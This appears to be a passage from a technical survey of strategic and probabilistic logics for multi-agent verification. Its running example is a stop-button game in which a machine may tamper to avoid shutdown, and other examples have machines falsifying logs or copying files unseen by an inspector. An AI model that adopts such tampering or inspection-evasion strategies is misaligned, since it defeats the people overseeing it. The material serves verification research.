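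Agents 1 and 2 have to keep this record correct. Suppose the machine's head should move one cell to the right.

1. In the history for the head's present cell, agent 1 can avoid an error only by announcing the move.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the separator next to it, so agent 1 makes the same announcement there.
3. This puts the play at the separator into a state where agent 2 must announce the move too.
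4. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator from the next cell, so agent 2 makes the announcement there as well, and that cell now holds the head.

For a left move, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, the agents cannot avoid the error. As long as it runs, their correct strategy is easy to compute. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability is mainly due to the agents' limited information.

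### Restrictions that help

The proof relies on two agents who each see something the other doesn't. Hierarchical information rules this out, because the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the one below. The blinded O and the auditor from the previous section satisfy this condition if the auditor can also read O's panel. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that model checking ATL\* is decidable under hierarchical information, using a general theorem that carries decidability results for classes of games over to the logic.

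The 2020 work extends this to strategy logic. It specifies observations for each strategy quantifier instead of each agent, so a formula can describe an agent that loses a sensor during play. A formula and a model together are hierarchical if strategies for inner quantifiers can always use at least as much information as those for outer quantifiers. An algorithm can test this condition in linear time. For such pairs, model checking and the existence of a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies are both decidable. The complexity is again a tower of k + 1 exponentials for simulation depth k, so these problems are still far from practical to solve.

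Another restriction requires all actions to be public, as in an auction where everyone hears every bid. The agents may start with private information, but they cannot communicate privately afterwards. Berthon and colleagues describe this condition as independent of the hierarchical one. They also list positive results for agents who all have the same information.

Bounding the agents' memory also restores decidability, because a finite model then has only finitely many strategies to check. If ψ contains no strategic claims, a positive answer for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ carries over to perfect recall, because agents who remember everything can act as if they remembered less. A negative answer does not, as the example of the doctor and the blood test showed.

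*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) connects imperfect information with hyperproperties, the requirements on several runs at once that Hyper Strategy Logic can express. Uniformity is a hyperproperty because checking it means comparing an agent's actions in runs that look the same to that agent. Conversely, a modeller can use imperfect information to compare several runs, by placing copies of a system side by side and letting the agents in each copy see only that copy.

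Using both translations, Beutner and Finkbeiner proved that strategy logic with imperfect information and Hyper Strategy Logic can express the same model-checking problems, as long as no strategic claims occur inside temporal ones. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, but a restriction that makes it decidable for one may now help with the other.

### Can any system meet the specification?

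Before building the model that model checking requires, a designer may want to know whether the specification is satisfiable, that is, true in at least one possible system. For example, the requirement ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X stopped ∧ ⟨⟨M⟩⟩X ¬stopped is not satisfiable, because two separate agents cannot force opposite results at the same step.

Satisfiability for ATL is EXPTIME-complete, so it is much harder than checking an explicit model. Govert van Drimmelen proved this for a set of agents fixed in advance. When the agents may vary with the formula, his method gave only a doubly exponential upper bound. Walther, Lutz and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete in that case too, in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete*. For ATL*, satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as model checking. Mogavero and colleagues proved that satisfiability for SL[1G] is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

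Model checking for full strategy logic (SL) is decidable, though it takes a great deal of computation, but satisfiability is undecidable. Mogavero and colleagues attribute the contrast with SL[1G], whose satisfiability is decidable, to the size of the models. A satisfiable SL[1G] formula always has a model in which the number of possible next steps stays below some limit, so an algorithm can search only those models. SL formulas can require models without any such limit. Satisfiability for SL becomes decidable if the designer fixes the number of available actions in advance.

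Pshenitsyn's September 2026 result, described earlier, shows that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding truth in second-order arithmetic. In his construction, the first move of a game picks a natural number, and a strategy's action at the second move shows whether that number belongs to the set the strategy encodes. Two moves are enough, so the proof needs no temporal operator except X. Catta, Galimullin and Murano, who found the gap in the earlier proof, had expected such a result to need more than X.

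Language models contributed to both of the 2026 results in this section. He and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to help with their proofs. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra generated the main proof of Pshenitsyn's result after he asked for a reduction from second-order arithmetic, and he then checked the proof himself.

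## Are the other agents enemies or rational players?

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that A has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the agents outside A do in the model, whether they are hostile, careless or broken. Often no such strategy exists, or the only ones that do are too cautious to be useful.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) compares a hospital elevator with a self-driving car. The elevator should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing one button, so it makes sense to prepare for any behaviour. The car must above all avoid killing anyone, and then reach its destination. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car in the garage. O has the same problem in the modified stop-button game, where only pressing the button immediately rules out harm, but then the machine does no work.

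*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) gives an example in which two agents share files. Each wants to download again and again but can do so only while the other uploads, and neither has any interest in uploading for its own sake. Neither agent can guarantee its goal, because the other may never upload.

Rational verification assumes that every agent has a known goal and pursues it sensibly, rather than assuming the worst case. This excludes behaviour that no agent would choose, and it can explain behaviour that a worst-case analysis merely allows. *Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) mentions the auction site eBay, where a fixed deadline leads bidders to hold back their bids until the last moment. A model of all possible bids would include this late bidding without giving any reason to expect it.

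### Equilibrium checking

In 2016, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, described this approach as a move from model checking to equilibrium checking. The input consists of a model, a property φ and a goal for each agent, usually an LTL formula. An agent prefers every path that satisfies its goal to every path that does not, and is otherwise indifferent. There are three main problems:

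- **E-Nash:** does φ hold in at least one Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?
- **Non-emptiness:** does the game have a Nash equilibrium at all?

The Nash formula of strategy logic expresses non-emptiness, and adding φ as a condition expresses E-Nash. A-Nash holds for φ exactly when E-Nash fails for ¬φ. E-Nash is the relevant problem if the designer can recommend an equilibrium to the agents, for example by publishing a protocol. Otherwise, the designer needs A-Nash.

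Suppose that O and M both want the machine to run forever, so that each has the goal G run. The game then has good and bad equilibria, including these three:

| O's strategy | M's strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| always wait | always work | the machine runs forever |
| always press | always tamper | the machine stops early |
| wait at the first step and in "tampering", but press if the machine is still in "run" at the second step or later | always tamper | harm |

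In the first, both agents achieve their goal. In the second, neither does, but neither could do so by changing only its own strategy. If O waited, M would tamper, and if M worked, O would still press. The third is similar. M could work at the first step instead of tampering, but O would then press at the second, so M would still miss its goal. O cannot keep the machine in "run" either, because M tampers immediately.

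E-Nash therefore holds for G run, but A-Nash does not. A-Nash fails even for G ¬harm, although both agents have the goal G run and O could easily prevent harm. It fails because G run does not distinguish an early stop from harm. Under the earlier goals, G ¬harm for O and G ¬stopped for M, no equilibrium leads to harm, because O could switch to pressing. In general, an agent that can guarantee its goal whatever the others do achieves it in every equilibrium.

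### Ruling out bad equilibria

Game theorists have proposed stricter kinds of equilibrium to exclude implausible ones. Brice describes two people, Adélaïde and Barthélémy, who can sign a document one after the other. They earn money only if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on Barthélémy refusing to sign even after Adélaïde has signed, when signing would earn him money. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. In this example, only the equilibrium in which both sign remains.

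Subgame perfection does not rule out either of the bad equilibria in the stop-button game, because O and M choose simultaneously. While the machine is still in "run", pressing and tampering are best replies to each other. Once it has left "run", neither goal can be achieved, so all behaviour is equally good.

Removing dominated strategies does exclude them. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the other agents might do, and better against something. An O that ever presses in "run" cannot achieve G run, but an O that always waits there achieves it if M always works. So waiting dominates pressing, and working dominates tampering for the same reason. Once both agents drop their dominated strategies, the machine runs forever.

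### The cost of checking equilibria

With LTL goals, E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness are 2EXPTIME-complete. Abate and colleagues attribute this to the need to search over strategies, as in LTL synthesis. Checking whether a given set of finite-state strategies is an equilibrium is only PSPACE-complete.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, found cases that take less computation by restricting the agents' goals. One restriction is to GR(1) formulas, which state that if certain things happen infinitely often, certain others do too, as in the fairness condition GF request → GF grant. Under the other, each agent receives a number in every state and maximises the long-run average of these numbers, called the mean payoff.

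| Agents' goals | Property φ | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

Checking an LTL property without considering equilibria also has PSPACE complexity, so assuming rationality does not raise the worst-case complexity class in the second and fourth rows.

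The method for GR(1) goals uses punishments. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a path can result from an equilibrium if, at every step, any agent that misses its goal on this path would gain nothing by deviating, because the others could then keep it from its goal forever. An algorithm can therefore look for a suitable path and check the possible punishments, without listing whole strategies. The path to harm in the stop-button game passes this test. If M works instead of tampering at the first step, the machine is still in "run", and O can punish M by pressing. (G run counts as a GR(1) goal here, because a machine that leaves "run" never returns, which makes G run equivalent to GF run.)

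These results assume perfect information. Abate and colleagues report that the problem becomes undecidable when three or more agents each see only part of the situation. EVE, a tool described in a later section, solves E-Nash and A-Nash under perfect information.

One agent's strategy is often already known, as when a manufacturer wants to certify a car's program. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) calls this agent the Leader and checks whether its strategy achieves its objective against every rational response of the others. The paper simplifies the problem by building the Leader's strategy into the game, so the Leader has no choices left to make. The strategy fails if the resulting game has an equilibrium in which the Leader does not achieve its objective.

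Brice's games are turn-based, and the complexity depends on how the agents measure success:

- With parity goals, which give each state a priority as in the automata described earlier, the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. The cost is far lower than for LTL because no formula has to be turned into an automaton.
- With mean payoffs, it is also coNP-complete.
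- With discounted payoffs, where later rewards count for less, it is at least as hard as a problem about sums of numbers that may or may not be decidable.
- With energy goals, where each agent must keep a running total such as a battery charge from falling below zero, it is undecidable.

These results hold for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

### The temptation of chaos

If the other agents have no rational response to the Leader's strategy, it is trivially true that the strategy works against every rational response. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos, because the strategy then counts as good when it leaves the other agents without any stable way to behave.

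This situation can arise when two players in a loop take turns deciding whether to leave. If the first player leaves, both receive 1 at every later step, and if the second leaves, both receive 2. If nobody ever leaves, the first averages 0 and the second 3. If the first player plans to leave, the second prefers to leave before that happens, so the first does better by waiting. But if the first always waits, the second stays in the loop for its 3, and the first does better by leaving. No subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, so if a Leader with no choices watches this game and always receives 0, rational verification still confirms that the Leader receives more than 1, or more than any other number.

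Brice's remedy is to consider the responses that are as rational as possible. The method finds the smallest tolerance ε at which an equilibrium exists if agents ignore gains of ε or less, then checks the Leader's payoff in all such equilibria. In the loop game, ε is 1, and the method correctly finds that the Leader's payoff is 0. For mean-payoff games, this version of the problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ (also called Δ₂ᴾ).

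Among the turn-based games that Brice studies, only mean-payoff games with subgame-perfect equilibria have this problem. Simultaneous moves can also cause it for Nash equilibria. In the earlier example, an inspector had time to read only one of two logs, and a machine could falsify one of them. This game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so A-Nash holds both for "the inspector catches the machine" and for "the machine escapes". An A-Nash result means little unless we also check that an equilibrium exists.

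### Rational synthesis

In rational synthesis, the designer looks for a strategy instead of checking a given one. Fisman and colleagues introduced the problem and illustrated it with the file-sharing agents. Suppose the first agent announces a tit-for-tat strategy of uploading at the first step and then copying whatever the second agent did one step earlier. The second agent can now download infinitely often only if it uploads infinitely often. If it is rational, it will do so, and the first agent will achieve its goal, which neither agent could guarantee against an enemy.

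Rational synthesis has two versions. In the cooperative version, used by Fisman and colleagues, the designer proposes strategies for all agents. The system must reach its goal if everyone follows the proposal, and the other agents must have no reason to deviate. In the non-cooperative version, the designer controls only the system, whose strategy must succeed against every rational response from the other agents.

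O can solve the non-cooperative version for G run by announcing that it will always wait in "run". M's only rational response is then to work forever. This succeeds even though A-Nash fails for the same property, because both bad equilibria depend on O pressing, or being ready to press, while the machine is in "run". The announcement rules that out, provided M knows about and believes it.

In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) compared cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis for games in which each player wants to reach a target at the lowest cost. Under Nash equilibria, cooperative synthesis is NP-complete. Non-cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete if only reaching the target matters. With costs it is EXPTIME-hard, and they left open whether any algorithm can solve it for two or more other players. They also studied other players who work together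 and choose an outcome where none of them can do better without another doing worse. The right model depends on whether the other agents can make agreements.

### When agents do not behave as assumed

Rational verification requires knowing what the other agents want. Bruyère and colleagues argue that this is often easier than modelling their behaviour in detail, especially when the agents are humans or advanced robots. But a mistake about an agent's goal can be dangerous. An O that waits in both "run" and "tampering" passes rational verification if M wants the machine to run, because M then works forever. If M wants to cause harm instead, the same strategy allows it to do so. An O that waits in "run" and presses in "tampering" does equally well with a cooperative M and also prevents a hostile M from causing harm.

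The second strategy is also safer against faults. If M prefers to work but tampers once because of a malfunction, only the second strategy prevents harm. A specification can therefore combine the two assumptions by requiring safety in the worst case and usefulness only against rational agents. The supervision formula from the section on strategy logic has this structure.

Rational agents may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Hawke's two generals have one equilibrium at dawn and another at dusk, and they win in both, so A-Nash holds for "victory". But they lose if one general follows the dawn equilibrium and the other follows the dusk one. A-Nash allows for uncertainty about which equilibrium the agents play, but it assumes they all play the same one.

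The definition of a Nash equilibrium also covers only deviations by one agent at a time. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, excludes outcomes that some group could improve on together. In the version that Abate and colleagues use, a group deviates only if all its members are sure to benefit, however the remaining agents react. This excludes both bad equilibria of the stop-button game, since O and M can switch together to waiting and working. For LTL goals, the core is never empty and ATL* can express it, but the core versions of E-Nash and A-Nash are still 2EXPTIME-complete. For protocols among agents who do not trust each other, Brice proposes using the strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members.

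People do not optimise perfectly, and Abate and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no work that built realistic models of human decisions into rational verification. Whether AI agents come closer to perfect optimisation than people do is an empirical question.

### Do language models play rationally?

The best language models come close to perfect play in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) generated new betting games with hidden cards, so that models could not have memorised the solutions. It computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose an action as good as any alternative in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. The models rarely randomised as an equilibrium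 strategy would, but in these games an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the strongest models. The hardest games in the benchmark were too large to solve.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes little difference whether we assume the other player is rational or an enemy, because an equilibrium strategy secures exactly what a player can guarantee in the worst case. The choice matters more when the players' interests partly agree, and in those games the evidence is less favourable to Nash equilibrium.

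In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play single-round games without communication. Each copy was told that the others were running the same model and was instructed to maximise its own reward. A score of 0 meant the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of 1 meant the payoff of the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In a group of games that included the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 and most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, whereas rational verification would have predicted 0.

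The models did not necessarily reason badly. A Nash equilibrium assumes that one agent can change its choice while the others' choices stay the same. Copies of one model may reason in the same way, so a copy that decides to cooperate has grounds to expect cooperation. This similarity is a disadvantage in games where the players have to choose different actions, and several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible outcome. In games between teams with three actions per agent, most open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only two frontier models, and those only in two-player games.

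In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked agents to maximise their own net utility over several rounds. Agents that knew the game was not zero-sum tried to maximise everyone's total utility instead, and did not play towards a Nash equilibrium. A verifier who assumed that these agents' goal was the one in their instructions would have been wrong.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about infinitely repeated games. It proves that agents who form expectations from past play and respond well to them eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, and argues that reasoning language models meet these conditions. This is compatible with the cooperation found elsewhere, because cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each player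 would punish the other for defecting. But repeated games usually have many equilibria, and the result does not determine which one the agents will reach.

Two models can also behave differently under identical rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid its true value. One small Llama model bid its true value in all 30 trials, and another did so in only one. The bidder with the highest value always won, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the difference. The second model bid between 75 and 100 for an item worth 90 to it, while the next bidder valued the item at 65. If that bidder bid close to its value, the second model's inaccurate bids cost it nothing, but they could have been costly against a rival that bid higher.

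### Between the two assumptions

Some logics relax the worst case without assuming an equilibrium. An ATL* formula can do this by including an assumption about the other agents, as with the fair railway controller. But if the assumption is written as an ordinary implication, the formula requires nothing once the assumption fails. For example, G ¬tampering → G ¬harm means that if M never tampers, harm never occurs. An O that always waits satisfies this formula, because M has tampered at least once on every path that leads to harm.

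Aniello Murano, Daniel Neider and Martin Zimmermann introduced Robust ATL in 2023 to prevent this. It replaces true and false with five degrees of truth. For G p, these correspond to p holding always, always from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. An implication is fully true only if its conclusion holds to at least the same degree as its assumption, so a small violation of the assumption allows only a small violation of the conclusion.

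Suppose M tampers at the first step and O waits twice. The path is then "run", "tampering", "harm", "harm", and so on. "No tampering" fails only once, so it always holds from some point on, which is the second-highest degree of truth. "No harm" holds for two steps and then never again, which is the fourth-highest degree. The implication is therefore not fully true, and O's strategy fails the stricter test. If O presses in "tampering", harm never occurs and the implication is fully true. The additional degrees do not raise the worst-case complexity of model checking, which remains polynomial on explicit models for robust ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for its extension, robust ATL*.

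Another middle position is to assume that the other agents avoid dominated strategies. An agent has dominance-based ability if it has a strategy that succeeds whenever they do so. This requires knowing the others' goals, but unlike an equilibrium, it doesn't require assuming that they correctly predict each other's behaviour. Romain Brenguier, Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur used the idea in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015), where each agent's strategy has to succeed against all undominated strategies of the others. Hawke's ability operator for the two generals rests on a similar assumption.

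How much this helps depends on M's goal. If M wants G run, then under all its undominated strategies it works for as long as the machine is in "run", so O can achieve G run by waiting. If M only wants G ¬stopped, tampering is not dominated, so O still has to be ready to press. Tampering succeeds against an O that would press at the second step if M worked but not if it tampered, whereas working fails against that O.

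Common knowledge of rationality means that every agent is rational, every agent knows this, every agent knows that the others know it, and so on. An agent can then rule out any strategy that would never be another agent's best choice, whatever that agent expects the others to do, and repeat the reasoning with the strategies that remain. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only defection, but many of the models tested by Sinishaw and colleagues did not defect.

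In the stop-button game with the shared goal G run, common knowledge of rationality rules out neither pressing nor tampering. Pressing is a best choice for O if O is certain that M will tamper, and tampering is a best choice for M if M is certain that O will press. Dominance excludes both because it compares strategies against everything the other agent might do, including what an agent considers impossible. Common knowledge of rationality also does not ensure an equilibrium. For example, O may wait in both states because it expects M to work, while M tampers because it expects O to press. This results in harm even though both agents are rational and both know this.

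## How are guarantees stated when chance plays a part?

In the original stop-button game, O always sees tampering in time to react. Now suppose the detector is imperfect. If O waits in "run" while M tampers, the next state is "tampering" with probability 0.9, and O can then press the button. With probability 0.1, the tampering goes unnoticed and the next state is "harm". All other transitions stay the same.

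O's goal is again G safe, which means avoiding both harm and an early stop forever. In ATL, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe is now false, because every strategy of O has some outcome that violates the goal. It would be false whether the detector missed one attempt in a million or nine in ten. Probabilistic versions of ATL can distinguish these cases, because their formulas state the probability a coalition can guarantee for its goal, whatever the other agents do.

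Here O can guarantee G safe with probability 0.9 and no more. If O waits in "run" and presses in "tampering", the goal fails only when M tampers and the detector misses it. M can tamper only once, because the machine never returns to "run" afterwards, so the goal fails with probability at most 0.1. O cannot do better, because M may tamper at the first step. If M does, O succeeds with probability 0.9 by waiting at that step and certainly fails by pressing.

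The result depends on M having a single attempt. If the machine went back to "run" after every catch, O would prevent harm in all of M's first ten attempts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and an M that kept trying would eventually cause harm with probability 1.

### Stochastic games and their logics

A stochastic multi-player game is a concurrent game structure whose transition function returns a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state. As before, a game is turn-based if only one agent chooses in each state, and concurrent if several may choose at once. If only one agent ever has a choice, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning under uncertainty.

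Strategies may also use chance by assigning each history a probability distribution over the available actions. Once every agent has a strategy, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, so each temporal formula is true with a definite probability. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For instance, if O always waits in "run" and M tosses a fair coin to choose between working and tampering, the path run, run, tampering has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225.

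Taolue Chen and Jian Lu introduced probabilistic ATL (PATL) in 2007. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] means that coalition A has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least q, whatever strategies the others use. In "run", ⟨⟨O⟩⟩P≥0.9[G safe] is true and ⟨⟨O⟩⟩P≥0.91[G safe] is false. A designer with no threshold in mind can instead ask for the highest probability O can guarantee, written ⟨⟨O⟩⟩Pmax=?[G safe], which is 0.9 here.

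Even a threshold of 1 is weaker than an ATL guarantee. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin eventually gets heads with probability 1, but the path on which every toss comes up tails still exists.

Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, added rewards to obtain the logic rPATL. A reward is a number that the model attaches to states, such as time spent or energy used. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩R≤x[F φ] means that A can keep the expected total reward before φ comes about at or below x. The designer also has to decide what total to assign if φ never comes about, and rPATL offers three choices:

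- Infinity suits the time an algorithm takes to finish, since never finishing is the worst result.
- The sum collected along the whole path suits energy, which the system uses up whether it finishes or not.
- Zero suits rewards that should count only if the task ends.

The last choice can make memory necessary. Suppose a player earns 1 in each round and may then either stop and keep the total or continue at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. A memoryless player does best by stopping with probability 1/9 in every round, which earns about 2.78 on average. A player who counts the rounds and stops after the ninth earns about 3.87 on average.

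### Why players randomise

The inspector can read only one of two logs, and the machine falsifies one of them. Neither can guarantee anything with a deterministic strategy. But if either one chooses a log by tossing a fair coin, the inspector finds the falsified log with probability 1/2, whatever strategy the other uses.

The inspector's best strategy may be to read one log more often than the other. Suppose that reading log A always reveals a falsification but reading log B reveals it only half the time. If the inspector reads A with probability x and B otherwise, the chance of detection is x when the machine falsifies A and (1 − x)/2 when it falsifies B. The inspector can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities, which is largest when the two are equal, at x = 1/3. The inspector should therefore read B, the less revealing log, twice as often as A, which guarantees detection with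 probability 1/3.

Such a one-step contest is called a matrix game. According to the minimax theorem, each matrix game has a value *v* such that one player can guarantee at least *v* and the other can prevent that player from getting more. Linear programming finds both the value and the probabilities with which the players should choose their moves. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows these probabilities, as long as the opponent chooses before learning the result of the toss.

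*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses the corresponding result for concurrent stochastic games with finitely many states. Randomised strategies therefore remove the gap that simultaneous moves create in ATL, where neither side may be able to force a result. In turn-based games, randomising does not let a player guarantee a higher probability of reaching a target. It also does not help O against the imperfect detector, because waiting in "run" is better than pressing, whatever M does.

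In some concurrent games, a player can get as close to the value as it likes but never reach it. Suppose a machine wants to copy a file and an inspector can inspect only once. The machine fails if it copies during the inspection. It succeeds if it copies at any other time, or if the inspector inspects while the machine is waiting. If the machine copies with probability 0.01 at each step, it succeeds with probability at least 0.99, and smaller positive copying probabilities bring this guarantee closer to 1. But no strategy guarantees success with probability 1, because the inspector can inspect at the first step at which the machine might copy, or never inspect if there is no such step.

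### How PRISM-games computes a value

PRISM-games extends PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Chen and colleagues built it for turn-based games, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended it to concurrent ones. The tool treats the coalition as one player and everyone else as the other, then works backwards from the goal.

For the imperfect detector, the calculation can start from the probability of being safe for zero further steps. This is 1 in "run", "tampering" and "caught", and 0 in "harm" and "stopped early". To add a step, the algorithm solves a small matrix game in each state, whose entries are the expected values of the next state. In "run" the first of these games is:

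| | M works | M tampers |
|---|---|---|
| O waits | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| O presses | 0 | 0 |

The value of "run" is 0.9, because O waits and M tampers. The value of "tampering" stays 1, because O can press. In the next round, the entry for waiting while M works falls to 0.9, since M can still tamper later. The value of "run" is again 0.9, and further rounds don't change any of the values.

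This procedure is called value iteration. For goals with a fixed number of steps, it gives an exact answer after that many iterations. For goals without a step limit, the values may only approach the answer. Suppose two players repeat rock-paper-scissors until one of them wins a round. A player can guarantee a win with probability 1/3 within one round, 4/9 within two and 13/27 within three. This probability approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

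The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Kwiatkowska and colleagues stop when the relative change between rounds becomes small, but they point out that this does not bound the error. For example, a system might at each step end in harm with probability one in ten million, shut down safely with the same probability, and otherwise continue. Harm eventually occurs with probability 1/2, but with a threshold of one in a million, the iteration stops after about 900,000 rounds and returns roughly 0.08. For turn-based games, some methods compute both a lower and an upper bound and stop when the two are close. In 2020, Kwiatkowska and colleagues left the extension to concurrent games for future work.

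### Equilibria with chance

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also added formulas for two coalitions whose goals are not opposed. The formula ⟨⟨A:B⟩⟩max≥x(P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]) means that A and B have a subgame-perfect equilibrium where the sum of the two probabilities is the highest possible and is at least x. To check this, PRISM-games finds all the equilibria of a game with two payoff tables in each state and keeps one with the largest total.

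In one example, two users share a wireless channel and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each succeeds only with probability q. When each user only wants its message to get through, in the best equilibria one user transmits before the other, so both are certain to succeed. When each wants to be among the first to get through, both transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability q.

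Choosing the equilibrium with the largest total is optimistic, as E-Nash is, because it does not rule out a worse equilibrium. For goals without a step limit, the method also requires play to settle each side's result with probability 1, because otherwise the values can oscillate forever. For these goals, it uses approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small ε by deviating.

In May 2026, it was still an open question whether exact equilibria always exist in such games, according to *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026). A counterexample published in 2004 turned out to be flawed. If the game ends after a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step always yields an equilibrium, so Rajasekaran and Vardi instead studied how hard it is to check proposed strategies.

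They found that checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, whereas checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, even though subgame perfection is the stricter condition. Checking subgame perfection only requires testing, at each point, whether an agent gains by changing one action and then returning to its strategy, and these tests are independent. An agent that deviates from a Nash equilibrium may need a long plan in which each action helps only because of later ones, so the algorithm has to work through the steps in order.

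### Households that gained by breaking the rules

Chen and colleagues used PRISM-games to study a protocol for sharing electricity in a neighbourhood, which PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* attributes to Hildmann and Saffre. The cost of running a task for one step equals the number of tasks running at that step, so ten simultaneous tasks cost 10 each and 100 in total. A household with a new task runs it immediately if the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise runs it only with an agreed probability. Earlier simulations had shown that this rule reduces peaks in demand and total cost as long as every household follows it.

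Chen and colleagues also used the model checker to study households that ignore the limit. They computed the best expected value per household that a coalition of such households could secure over three days. Single households and small groups did better by ignoring the limit than any larger group could by working together, so each household had a reason to break the rule. They then allowed the network manager to cancel one task per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit, which made cooperation among all households the best option.

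The largest model had seven households, 6,241,312 states and 19,678,246 transitions. It took three and a half minutes to build and under 18 minutes to check. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of households, and a model with eight households was too large.

In a second study, up to five sensors had to agree on the best of three targets, though some might be faulty and behave in the worst possible way. The model with five sensors had 100,032 states. Larger coalitions of working sensors recovered faster from a bad initial agreement. But when recovery also had to stay within an energy budget, a single sensor did better than any larger coalition, perhaps because the budget counted only the coalition's own energy. These results are upper bounds on performance, since the analysis assumes that working sensors know which others are faulty.

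PRISM also lists studies of urban driving and of drone missions with a human in the loop.

### What becomes harder, and what becomes impossible

With perfect information, chance adds little to the known worst-case complexity. Chen and colleagues show that checking rPATL on turn-based games is in both NP and coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. The result excludes the reward variant that assigns zero to unfinished paths, and it assumes that step limits are written in unary rather than binary. Chen and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, whereas ATL has one. Checking the extension rPATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*.

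Under imperfect information, a single agent with perfect recall only needs to track which states are possible if chance plays no part. When it does, the agent also needs to track how likely each state is, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values. *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing earlier work, that PATL model checking is undecidable in this setting even for a coalition of one.

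Their own logic keeps to memoryless strategies and adds clocks that run in continuous time. In their example, a voter wants to vote for candidate 1 within 8 time units and with probability at least 0.8, despite possible coercion:

| Way of voting | Time window | Probability of avoiding coercion |
|---|---|---|
| by mail | 1 to 7 | 0.9 |
| over the internet | 6 to 9 | 0.6 |
| at a polling station | 10 to 11 | 0.99 |

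The polling station is safest but opens too late, and the internet is too risky, so the voter should vote by mail. Checking such formulas takes at most exponential time for deterministic strategies and doubly exponential time for randomised ones.

The implementation handles only deterministic strategies. The tool IMITATOR finds the voter's strategies that can meet the deadline, and PRISM then computes the maximum probability for each. A worst-case guarantee would need the minimum, since the other agents may not make the choices that suit the voter. With six voters, the computation took about two hours for one candidate and ran out of memory for two.

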